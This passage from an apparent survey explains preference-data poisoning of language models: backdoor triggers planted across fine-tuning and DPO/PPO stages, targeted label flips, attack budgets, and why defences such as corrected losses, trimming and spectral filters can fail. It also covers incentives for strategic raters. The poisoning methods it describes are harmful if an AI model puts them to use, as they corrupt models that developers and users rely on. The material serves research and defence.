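Some attackers write their own responses. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker added preference pairs to public datasets to make a model praise or criticise a target such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees. With 2,000 such pairs added to 44,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the reward model ranked responses that praised the target above the original winners 95% of the time, up from 31%. For responses that criticised the target, the figure rose from 14% to 80%. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 72%.

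On Stanford Human Preferences, 1% poison raised how often the reward model preferred the attacker's responses from 62% to 91% for praise and from 67% to 89% for criticism. The clean reward model may have already favored these responses because a language model had written them, while Reddit users had written the originals. Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained a language model on the answers that the poisoned reward model scored highest out of 32 attempts. In most of their experiments, one round of this training at least doubled how often the model wrote what the attacker wanted. PoisonBench later tested similar attacks on newer models.

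A model can fit poisoned preference pairs without the attack working reliably on new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained two models, Pythia and Qwen, with DPO on Anthropic's data, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The share of poisoned training pairs on which the model favoured the attacker's response rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. On new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time for Pythia and 7% for Qwen.

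Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO trains the model to rank one response above another, not to write it. Suppose a model would write the attacker's response once in a million attempts and the alternative once in 10,000. Training could swap these odds, and the model would then favour the attacker's response but still almost never write it.

### How many examples are enough?

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study this question mathematically. Their attacker adds invented comparisons to an honest dataset to make the trained model match a target on all prompts. The attacker knows how the developer trains the model and can create a pair with any desired difference in features. The reward is again a weighted sum of fixed features.

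For RLHF with comparisons of single responses, they prove that some attack succeeds with at most about

$$\frac{\lambda\|\omega\|^2 + 2\bar{n}\|\omega\|}{0.28}$$

added comparisons. Here n̄ is the number of honest comparisons, ω is the vector of reward weights that leads to the target model, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. If λ and ‖ω‖ are both 1, four comparisons are enough when the attacker supplies the whole dataset. With 10,000 honest comparisons, the formula gives about 72,000.

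That is seven times the amount of honest data and is certain to be enough, but a cleverer attack might need far fewer examples. Yang, Xu and Lai say the result shows that the number of examples an attacker needs grows in proportion to the amount of honest data, but the theorem gives only an upper limit on what the best attack requires.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues prove an upper limit that also grows in proportion to the honest data, and a minimum of about

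$$\frac{\lambda D^2}{0.28} - \bar{n}$$

where D is the distance between the parameters of the target and the starting model. With λ = 1 and D = 10, the attacker needs at least 360 comparisons if there are no honest ones. Each honest comparison lowers this minimum by one, since in principle it might already favour the attacker's target. With 360 or more honest comparisons, the bound says nothing.

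Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO's resistance to poisoning improves relative to RLHF's as the target gets further from the starting model. They note that their minimum is informative only if the target is far enough away or the honest dataset is small enough. Preference datasets for language models typically contain tens of thousands of pairs, so the result is a weak guide to which method is safer in practice. In the experiments on multistage training described below, DPO was much easier to poison.

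The theory also seems to conflict with the finding of Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor however much clean text the model was trained on. The results probably differ because the two attackers have different goals. If an attacker wants to change the model's behavior on every prompt, many honest comparisons counteract the attack, and adding more makes it harder. Honest data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so adding more does little to counteract the backdoor. This may also be why unrelated feedback gave little protection in the experiments of Hilel and colleagues.

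### Poisoning more than one stage

Developers usually train a language model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before training it on preferences. The two datasets can come from different sources. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both datasets to plant a trigger that made the models comply with harmful requests. They used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

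Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse made the attack succeed on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger. Training on clean preferences afterwards, with either DPO or PPO, reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero, so a developer who tested only the finished model would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

The next table shows the results for Qwen3 1.7B when the preference data for DPO were also poisoned. The number of preference pairs is based on an assumed dataset size of about 42,500, which Pathmanathan and colleagues give for the same data.

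| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% of refusals (180) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (about 640) | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (about 850) | 100% |
| 0.5% of refusals (about 22) | 1% (about 425) | 100% |
| 2% of refusals (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | 60.8% |

Adding about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples, which had no lasting effect alone, therefore let the attacker use several hundred fewer preference pairs. Sanderson and colleagues add the percentages from the two stages and treat the sum as one budget, but these percentages are shares of datasets of very different sizes. They describe the last row as a larger budget than the one above it (2.5% against 1.5%), although it contains fewer poisoned examples (about 300 against 450), so its lower success rate is less surprising than it looks.

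With PPO, the attack depended on poisoning both the fine-tuning data and the preference data. Poisoning the reward model's data alone had almost no effect, even at 5%, and clean preference training removed a backdoor introduced in fine-tuning. Poisoning 2% of the refusals and 5% of the preference pairs together produced a strong attack on the larger models, but not on Qwen3 1.7B. The attackers picked examples at random for both DPO and PPO, so these results are better evidence than the comparison by Pathmanathan and colleagues that DPO is easier to poison.

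The strongest results come from one attacker who uses the same trigger at both the fine-tuning and preference stages, although the paper's summary describes separate adversaries who become dangerous together. In a test on Llama-3 8B with a different trigger at each stage, the attackers hardly helped each other. After DPO, the preference-stage trigger lowered the answers' average score on a clean reward model from 1.14 to −5.23, while the fine-tuning trigger lowered it only to 0.44. After PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the preference-stage trigger had almost none.

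An extra stage of clean training can also disrupt an attack. When Sanderson and colleagues ran clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with a poisoned reward model, the backdoor from fine-tuning largely disappeared, and PPO did not restore it. But a backdoor planted during DPO survived PPO with a poisoned reward model.

### From the laboratory to a deployed model

Most of these experiments used open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Even Jian and Yang's October 2026 study went no higher than 8 billion. It is unclear whether larger models would be safer. Attack success in PoisonBench didn't fall steadily as models got larger, and in the PPO experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, only the smallest model resisted.

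The experiments also simulated the honest users. Researchers mixed poisoned data into a fixed public dataset, trained once and measured the result. None of the experiments followed a poisoned model through further rounds of feedback from people. If a deployed model started repeating a false headline, real users would see it, and their complaints could help correct the model in the next round of training. But the change could also spread if users believed the headline and gave it a thumbs-up.

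In some tests, the attacker also controls an unrealistically large share of the data. In the experiments on invented facts, the attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 ratings, or 10%. If a company collected a million ratings, the same share would be 100,000, which would be hard for one person to produce unnoticed. A few hundred would be easy, but Hilel and colleagues never tested more than 10,000 clean examples, so their results don't show whether a few hundred would work among a million.

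Companies may already remove suspicious ratings or limit how much any one user contributes. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that private filters may block their attack, and they told major providers about the attack. Sanderson and colleagues point out that an attacker has no preference labels to falsify when a method such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is used with fixed rules for scoring answers.

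Other routes are more open to outsiders. Baumgärtner and colleagues note that developers often train on public preference datasets to save money, and report that their own poisoned responses were hard to tell from the originals. Whoever publishes such a dataset controls every example in it. Stanford Human Preferences took its labels from Reddit votes, which anyone with an account can cast.

All the attacks described here were laboratory experiments, not confirmed cases of someone poisoning a deployed model's preference data. Outsiders would struggle to confirm such a case because they would need to see the company's feedback data and know how the company had filtered it.

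## Which defences protect language-model training from false labels?

Defences work best when false labels are random and the developer knows how many there are. They do much worse when an attacker chooses which labels to flip, and a method built for random errors can then make the attack stronger.

### What random flips do

Suppose response A's reward is one point above response B's, so honest raters prefer A 73% of the time. If a faulty labelling tool reverses 20% of the labels at random, A's recorded share falls to 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% = 64%. A Bradley-Terry fit estimates a reward gap of 0.57 from that 64%. More data doesn't help, because the estimate converges to 0.57 instead of the true gap of 1.

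False labels shrink large gaps most. When 20% of labels are false, a true gap of 4 is estimated as 1.32, and no estimate can exceed 1.39, which corresponds to 80% of labels favouring one response. The responses keep their order if fewer than half the labels are false, but the size of the gap also affects training. For a true gap of 1, with β = 0.1 and 20% of labels false, the model's odds of writing A instead of B rise only about 300-fold, instead of 22,000-fold.

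### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the DPO loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Let ε be the share of flipped labels, L(w, l) the DPO loss for the recorded label, and L(l, w) the loss for the opposite label. The corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

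To see why it works, write L⁺ for the loss on the label that the rater really gave and L⁻ for the loss on its opposite. The recorded label is the rater's own with probability 1 − ε and the opposite with probability ε, so the average corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left[(1-\varepsilon)L^+ - \varepsilon L^-\right] + \varepsilon\left[(1-\varepsilon)L^- - \varepsilon L^+\right]}{1-2\varepsilon} = L^+$$

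The L⁻ terms cancel. The coefficients of L⁺ add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L⁺. For example, if the model already scores A one point above B and a rater prefers A, the clean loss is 0.31. With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 when the preference is recorded correctly and 1.65 when it is flipped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which equals the clean loss.

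The correction gives every label more weight in training, including the false ones. Plain DPO gives each label a weight between 0 and 1, and the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 when 20% of labels are flipped and 2 when 40% are. The true labels have to outweigh the false ones, which takes more data. By the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, the method needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as plain DPO needs on clean data, or 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

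In one experiment, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The corrected loss reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data, while plain DPO reached 0.88. Conservative DPO, an earlier remedy, reached 0.83. It adds the second loss, which the corrected loss subtracts. Adding it keeps the model from becoming overconfident but shrinks the gap further, from 0.57 to 0.34 in the example above.

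The developer has to supply the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the rate is known, and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. Overestimating the rate exaggerates the fitted preferences. If the developer assumes that 20% of labels are flipped but every label is honest, a true reward gap of 1 is fitted as 2.04, and the fitted gap grows without limit for any response that wins more than 80% of its comparisons.

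### Why chosen flips defeat the correction

The cancellation requires every label to have the same chance of being false. Suppose a dataset covers ten topics equally, and an attacker flips every label on two of them. The developer sets ε = 0.2, which correctly matches the overall flip rate of 20%. But on the two attacked topics, the better response now wins only 27% of the recorded comparisons. Plain DPO would learn a gap of −1 there. The correction treats some of the remaining votes for the better response as errors and learns a gap of −2.04, about twice as large in the wrong direction.

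Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, found the same weakness in an experiment. They flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and gave the correction the true flip rate. They then measured the KL divergence between the trained model and one trained on clean data, across 100 candidate responses per prompt, where 0 means no difference. Under random flips, the correction reduced the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010. Under a targeted attack, which chose flips to push the model in the opposite direction from clean training, the correction raised it from 0.289 to 1.079.

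### Removing the pairs that could do most damage

Yang and colleagues designed a defence against an attacker who may flip any K labels in a fixed dataset of N. The developer knows an upper limit on K but not which labels are false, and has no clean data for comparison.

The defence uses the same property of log-linear DPO as their earlier attack: flipping a label shifts the gradient by a constant vector. The length of this vector is

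$$s_i = \beta \,\| \text{features of one response} - \text{features of the other} \|$$

This score doesn't depend on which response is labelled the winner, so an attacker who flips labels can't change it. Trim-K removes the K highest-scoring pairs before training, then minimises the average DPO loss on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives them low weights. Neither method is designed to identify false labels.

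For any choice of K flips, the gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

$$b + \frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

Here *b* is the change that removing the pairs would cause even if every label were honest, and δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. Dividing the sum by the curvature of the loss gives an upper bound on the distance between the trained and clean parameters, however long training lasts. The proof assumes that training stays within a bounded region around the starting model.

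Yang and colleagues bound *b* by (Kδ + the sum of the K highest scores)/N. With this bound, the guarantee for trimming is always weaker than the one plain DPO already has, because without any defence K flips can shift the gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. If all pairs had the same score *s* and K were 30% of the data, the limits on the shift would be 0.3*s* without trimming and 1.03*s* with it. Trimming improves the worst case only if the removed pairs affect training in much the same way as the others, so that *b* is small.

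The next table gives the divergence from the clean model in the same experiment. "Pull" is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with pull | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 if K = 0; 0.018 if K = 48,000 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
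| Trim-K with pull | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Corrected loss | 0 if ε = 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best against an attacker who flipped exactly the pairs it removes. The targeted attack spread its flips more widely, so trimming caught only 42% of them, discarded many honest labels and did slightly worse than no defence. Most of the protection against that attack came from the pull, which cut the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K lowered it only to 0.118. WDPO, a method for populations of raters that differ from the training data, had the lowest divergence, but its divergence from the clean model was almost as high without an attack, so it may learn little from any labels.

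When few labels are flipped, the defence also does more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels in three datasets of 6,000 comparisons each. With 5% flipped, every version with the pull ended up further from the clean model than undefended DPO did. On Stanford Human Preferences, the divergence was 0.030 for Trim-K with the pull and 0.015 for undefended DPO. With 30% flipped, Trim-K with the pull was closer to the clean model on that dataset, with a divergence of 0.039 compared with 0.110 for undefended DPO.

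In another test, where 20% of the labels were false, Yang and colleagues chose K by comparing the results with those of a clean model on held-out data. In eight of nine runs of Trim-K without the pull, the best choice was to remove nothing. A real developer couldn't choose K this way because it requires a clean model, and a developer who had one wouldn't need the defence.

These experiments trained 384 weights on top of a fixed text-embedding model. In a full language model, the effect of flipping a label changes during training, so scores calculated at the start may become outdated. Yang and colleagues tried a very small nonlinear model but have no guarantee for it.

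### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Raters probably make more mistakes on some pairs than others, for instance when both answers are long. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore let the flip rate vary. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), minimises

$$L_{\text{FA}} = -\log\left[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\right]$$

where *p* is the model's probability that an honest rater would prefer the recorded winner, and ε_x is the estimated chance that this particular label is false. A small logistic model predicts ε_x from the lengths of the two responses, how probable the language model finds them, and the current reward gap. Training alternates between this small model and the language model.

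FA-DPO and the corrected loss treat surprising labels very differently. The next table shows how strongly a single label influences the model when the flip rate is 20%.

| Recorded label | Plain DPO | Corrected loss | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a gap of 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Contradicts a gap of 1 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| Contradicts a gap of 4 | 0.98 | 1.32 | 0.05 |

Under FA-DPO, a single contrary label has almost no influence once the model is confident. This protects the model from false labels when its preference is right, but makes a wrong preference harder to correct. If ε_x is exactly 50%, a label has no influence, and above 50%, training moves the model towards the response recorded as the loser.

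The flip rate ε_x is hard to estimate. A 64% share for A could mean a gap of 1 with 20% flips or a gap of 0.57 with none, and the labels on that pair aren't enough to tell which. FA-DPO can separate the two only if the flips follow a pattern in the features. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the same model as clean data if the flip rates are right, and that training finds the right flip rates if the model's preferences are already right. Neither result shows that flip rates and preferences can be learned together from a poor start. In one dataset with 20% flips, training the flip model first raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

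The tests of FA-DPO used simulated flips that followed a logistic rule based on the same kinds of features, but FA-DPO could use only the lengths. With 40% of the labels flipped on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 79% of clean test pairs correctly after FA-DPO and 65% after plain DPO. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 78% and 62%. With the corrected loss, Llama did no better than with plain DPO, and the smaller Pythia-1B ranked 48% of pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. So uneven flips can make the correction fail even if nobody chose them to do harm.

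FA-DPO was about as accurate with 40% of labels flipped as with 20%, probably because the flips followed a rule that the method could learn and then use to reverse them. An attacker who selected pairs by subject instead of length would leave no such rule to learn.

### Guarantees for a corrupted share of the data

An online learner can collect more comparisons where it is uncertain, and the uncertainty weights described earlier make use of this. An offline learner has a fixed dataset, so its protection depends on data coverage, meaning how much the dataset reveals about each feature that matters. If only 20 of 10,000 comparisons involve responses that differ in politeness, an attacker who can falsify 1% of the dataset, or 100 comparisons, can falsify all 20 and control what the model learns about politeness.

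Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give guarantees against an attacker who sees the whole dataset and changes a share ε of its records, including both labels and responses. Their method first estimates the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood:

1. Fit a reward to the data.
2. Keep the share 1 − ε of comparisons that this reward explains best.
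3. Fit the reward again to those comparisons, and repeat until the fit stops improving noticeably.

When coverage is incomplete, the method also identifies other rewards consistent with the data and chooses behaviour that does well even under the least favourable of them.

The harm an attacker can do depends on the data's coverage. Under uniform coverage, the compared responses differ by at least ξ in every direction of the feature space, and the bound on lost reward grows almost in proportion to ε/ξ, where ε is the corrupted share of the data. If the data mainly cover what the best policy would do, the bound grows as √ε or as the fourth root of ε, depending on the exact condition. Reducing the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% cuts the bound by a factor of about 100 with uniform coverage, but by a factor of only 10 or about 3 under the weaker conditions.

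Uniform coverage is a demanding condition for a large model. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which supplied part of the method, gives a bound that is informative only if ε is no larger than ξ. Mandal and colleagues require ξ to be at least 5ε. If each response is represented by a vector of 4,096 features with length at most 1, ξ can't exceed 4/4,096, because the variation has to be shared among all the directions. The guarantee then holds only if at most one record in about 5,000 is corrupted, or eight in a dataset of 42,500 comparisons.

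Trimming also distorts honest data. If every comparison had a true gap of 1 in A's favour and all labels were honest, removing the worst-fitting 20% would discard most of the 27% of labels that favoured B. A's share would rise from 73% to 91%, and the fitted gap from 1 to 2.4. Mandal and colleagues have tested their approach in a simulated grid world and leave language models to future work.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the approach to several decision-makers with different preferences, such as autonomous vehicles sharing a road. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by changing its own behaviour alone. The error bound again grows almost in proportion to ε with uniform coverage, but it grows as √ε if the data cover only an equilibrium and departures from it by a single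 agent. Both bounds also grow in proportion to the number of agents.

Neither algorithm is practical, because finding a Nash equilibrium takes too much computation in general. Nika and colleagues therefore offer a faster version that keeps the √ε rate but finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this weaker equilibrium, a shared plan coordinates the agents, and no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it.

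### Filtering out suspicious data

A developer could instead remove suspicious examples before or during training. Filtering by loss relies on the model fitting false labels poorly, so that they have a high loss. This can fail for the same reason as trimming, since honest minority opinions also have a high loss. A successful attack makes the filter less reliable, because once a model has learned the false preference, honest labels that contradict it have a high loss. Yang and colleagues tested DR-DPO, which gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. Under targeted flips, DR-DPO's divergence from the clean model was 1.066, compared with 0.289 for plain DPO. Even under random flips, its divergence was twice that of plain DPO.

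Anomaly filters look for examples that stand apart from the rest. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested one from image classification, called a spectral filter, on language models trained on preferences. It finds the direction in which the model's internal representations of the examples vary most, then removes the examples furthest along it. In image classifiers, a backdoor trigger produces a strong enough signal to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. In the language models, the two groups did not separate, even when 5% of the data was poisoned and the backdoor worked. The attackers had selected their examples to make the attack effective, not to evade this filter.

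Filtering by source doesn't require the developer to recognise a false label. Limiting how many labels each account can contribute also lets the developer bound the number that come from one attacker. If the limit is 20 and the developer is confident that nobody controls more than 50 accounts, one attacker can contribute at most 1,000 labels. Methods such as Trim-K need this kind of number. But the limit discards honest work by the most active raters, and it doesn't help with a public dataset supplied entirely by one publisher. Weighting raters by their past accuracy is less strict, but an attacker can first build up a good record.

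### What each defence requires

| Defence | What the developer must know | Cost on clean data | Attackers who know of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss | The flip rate, equal for all pairs | None if the rate is set to 0; an overestimate exaggerates gaps | No guarantee or test |
| Trim-K, with or without pull | An upper limit on the number of flips | Divergence of 0.018 if K is 30% of the data; 0.069 from the pull alone | Guarantee for fixed features, but no test |
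| FA-DPO | Features that predict false labels | None visible: 73% accuracy on Pythia-1B, against 68% for DPO | No guarantee or test |
| Trimmed maximum likelihood | The corrupted share, and that coverage is good | Loses honest minority votes | Guarantee for linear rewards, but no language-model test |
| Spectral filter | How much data to remove | Loses that share of honest data | Not tested, but it missed ordinary poison |
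| Limit per account | Who supplied each label | Loses labels from active honest raters | Not tested in these studies |

A guarantee that holds for every possible set of flips also covers an attacker who knows the defence, but it describes only the worst case. Experiments could show how much such an attacker achieves in practice. Against Trim-K, the attacker could calculate the same scores, avoid the K pairs that the developer will remove and choose the most useful flips among the rest. Yang and colleagues instead fixed each set of flips before training the defences. Their targeted attack did not account for the trimming rule, yet 58% of its flips remained after trimming.

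## What happens when raters have a stake in the result?

Some raters exaggerate their preferences to make the model suit their own tastes. This differs from making random mistakes or trying to sabotage the model. Researchers have designed methods that leave such raters little or nothing to gain by lying, but these methods either ignore how strongly people care or depend on an outside check that the company training the model can trust.

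### How exaggeration moves an average

Suppose three raters judge how likely response A is to be better than response B. Their honest answers are 20%, 60% and 70%, and the company trains on the average, 50%. Each rater wants the result to be close to their own honest answer. The third rater can raise it to 60% by reporting 100%. If the first rater responds by reporting 0%, the average falls to about 53%. The second can then bring it back to 60% by reporting 80%. All three are now lying, and none of them would gain by changing their report.

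*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) compares raters who have a stake in the result to weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast.

Raters who can only choose A or B can exaggerate by always choosing their favourite, even if an honest rater with the same preference would choose it only, say, 73% of the time. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that ordinary RLHF has the same average effect on people's welfare as answering each prompt by picking a rater at random and copying one of that rater's choices. So a rater who always picks A pulls the model further towards A than an honest rater with the same preference does. Once everyone does this, nobody can exaggerate further, but the labels no longer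 show which preferences are strong. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the mix of prompts is the same in training and in use.

A rater can also help a favourite response by voting against its main rival. An and Du (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training implicitly ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each response wins. Suppose three raters rank three responses B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. B wins 80% of its comparisons and A wins 70%. If the two who prefer A falsely vote for C over B, B's share drops to 60% and A comes first, although three of the five raters prefer B to A.

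### Why the median can fail

The median of the three honest answers in the first example is 60%. If the third rater reports 100% instead of 70%, the median stays at 60%. That rater could move it only by reporting less than 60%, which would push it further from 70%. Similarly, the first rater could move it only by reporting more than 60%, which would push it further from their own view. The second rater already has the result they want. So in a one-off vote, raters who want the result to match their own view do best by answering honestly.

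Hao and Duan's raters instead want as much total weight as possible in the company's decisions over all rounds. Under the median, the rater whose report the system selects gets all the weight, so everyone tries to report what the others will report. Hao and Duan prove that the reports can settle on any number, even one that nobody believes. This failure comes from what the raters want and would occur even in a single round.

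Another weakness of the median and the average is that neither uses earlier rounds to identify reliable raters. Suppose one of three raters always predicts correctly which response will turn out better, and the other two are always wrong. Under squared error, the average has a loss of about 0.44 per round and the median has a loss of 1. After 1,000 rounds, their total losses are about 444 and 1,000, while the reliable rater's is zero. Regret here is the loss in excess of the best single rater's, and for both methods it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

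### Rewarding accuracy with influence

Hao and Duan's mechanism gives more influence to raters whose reports turn out to be accurate. Each round has four steps:

1. For each pair in a batch, every rater reports the chance that the first response is better.
2. The system takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the model on it with DPO. All raters start with a weight of 1.
3. Customers use the new model, and their experience shows which response in each pair was really better.
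4. The system lowers each rater's weight according to the squared error of their reports.

If *q* is the report and *o* is the outcome (1 if the first response was better and 0 if not), the new weight is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\left[1 - \alpha \times \text{average of } (q-o)^2\right]$$

where α sets how harshly the system punishes errors.

A rater who believes that the first response has a 70% chance of being better expects a loss of

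$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (q-0.7)^2$$

A rater who believes 70% and reports 70% has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.30, because the rater loses nothing 70% of the time and loses 1 the other 30%. Reporting 50% gives 0.25. The last term in the formula is zero only for an honest report, whatever the rater believes.

For five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.12. If the rater's belief is right and losses match these averages, an honest rater ends with 7.9% of the starting weight, and one who always reports 100% with 2.6%. All weights shrink, but only their relative size matters, so the honest rater has about three times as much influence.

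| Method | Regret over T rounds with N raters |
|---|---|
| Average | Can grow in proportion to T |
| Median | Can grow in proportion to T |
| Hao and Duan's mechanism | At most 3√(T ln N / 2) |

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. For five raters and 100 rounds, the limit on regret is 27, or 0.27 per round. A system that ignored the raters and always answered 50% would lose only 0.25 per round. After 10,000 rounds the limit falls to 0.027 per round, but at one round a week, which Hao and Duan give as a typical pace, that would take 190 years. Actual regret may be much lower. In their simulation, the weights of five raters came to reflect each rater's accuracy within 100 rounds. The raters' preferences were randomly generated, so the simulation doesn't show how people would respond to the incentive.

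### Is there a later outcome, and is weight all that raters want?

The mechanism needs a trustworthy verdict on each pair, but a company that had customers' verdicts on every pair could train on those instead. A more practical version would check a random sample of pairs, chosen after the raters have reported. Sampling this way leaves the expected loss from each report unchanged. The verdicts would still have to be accurate. If 20% of them were reversed at random, a true 70% chance would appear as 62%, and a rater who knew this would do best to report 62%.

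Hao and Duan also assume that raters expect the outcome to match their own preferences. Suppose a rater likes formal answers but knows that customers choose casual ones 80% of the time. The rater does best by reporting a 20% chance that the formal answer wins. The mechanism therefore rewards good forecasts of what customers like, and raters with unusual tastes lose influence if they report those tastes honestly.

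The assumption that raters care only about their weight is harder to defend. With five equally weighted raters, one who reports 100% instead of 70% raises the current average by 6 percentage points. The lie lowers that rater's expected weight in the next round by only about 1%, from 20% of the total to about 19.8%. A rater who cares about the current model may well accept that loss, and in the last round raters have no future weight to lose.

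Even a rater who wants only influence has a slight reason to lie. The proof uses the rater's own weight, but influence depends on their share of the total weight. Suppose two raters have equal weight, α is 0.12, and one of them reports 100%. By the mechanism's formula, if the other believes the probability is 70%, they get the largest expected share in the next round by reporting about 69%.

### What truthfulness costs in accuracy

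*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that raters care about the final model. It shows that two existing methods for combining different people's rewards are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting.

In one example, rater 1 cares only about one feature of a response, say detail, and rater 2 cares only about another, say warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters report honestly, the company picks A because its total value is 1, compared with 0.75 for B. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as rater 2 likes it, their reports on warmth cancel out and the company picks B. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5. In the worst case, one such rater among many can reduce the average reward to almost nothing.

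However, strategyproof methods can also do badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, the worst-case average reward of any such method is at most 1/*k* of the best possible, or 20% with five raters. The proof uses a classic voting result that, when there are many possible responses, a strategyproof rule must essentially either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. If it follows one rater and the others get nothing from that choice, the average reward is 1/*k* of what that rater gets.

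They therefore settle for a method under which lying gains little. It fits a separate reward to each rater's labels and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labels per rater. The loss in average reward is at most of the order of

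$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features and κ is larger when the labels cover the relevant features poorly. With 16 features, 100 raters and κ = 1, the first term is 0.4, and the second falls to 0.4 only when each rater provides a million labels. These figures leave out constants, and the true loss may be smaller. The guarantee also assumes that the company can adjust each feature independently, which isn't possible in the example above, where the more detailed response has no warmth.

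The first term arises because a median ignores how strongly raters hold their preferences. If three raters give warmth weights of 0, 0 and 9, the average is 3 but the median is 0.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study random dictatorship, a fully strategyproof method. For each prompt, it picks a rater at random and gives the response that rater prefers. A rater's report matters only when that rater is picked, and then the rater does best by answering honestly. A single model can reproduce the same average effects. But if 99 raters prefer A by 0.01 and one prefers B by 10, the method gives A 99% of the time, although B has about ten times the total value. The worst-case loss has no limit. On four real datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the method lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. The researchers calculated this from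 the recorded choices of people who had no reason to lie.

### Paying and checking annotators

A company can also use money to make lying unprofitable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two approaches. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments charge people for the loss their reports impose on others. In the example of detail and warmth, rater 1's lie would leave rater 2 worse off by 0.5, so rater 1 would pay 0.5 to gain 0.25. Peer prediction rewards people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so it doesn't need a known right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that payments for truthful reports are often impractical.

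Paid annotators also have a simpler stake: they want to earn their fee with little effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model annotators who judge some pairs carefully and guess on the rest. They calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels to tell a diligent annotator from a careless one with reasonable confidence. For an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, that is up to half of the week's labels.

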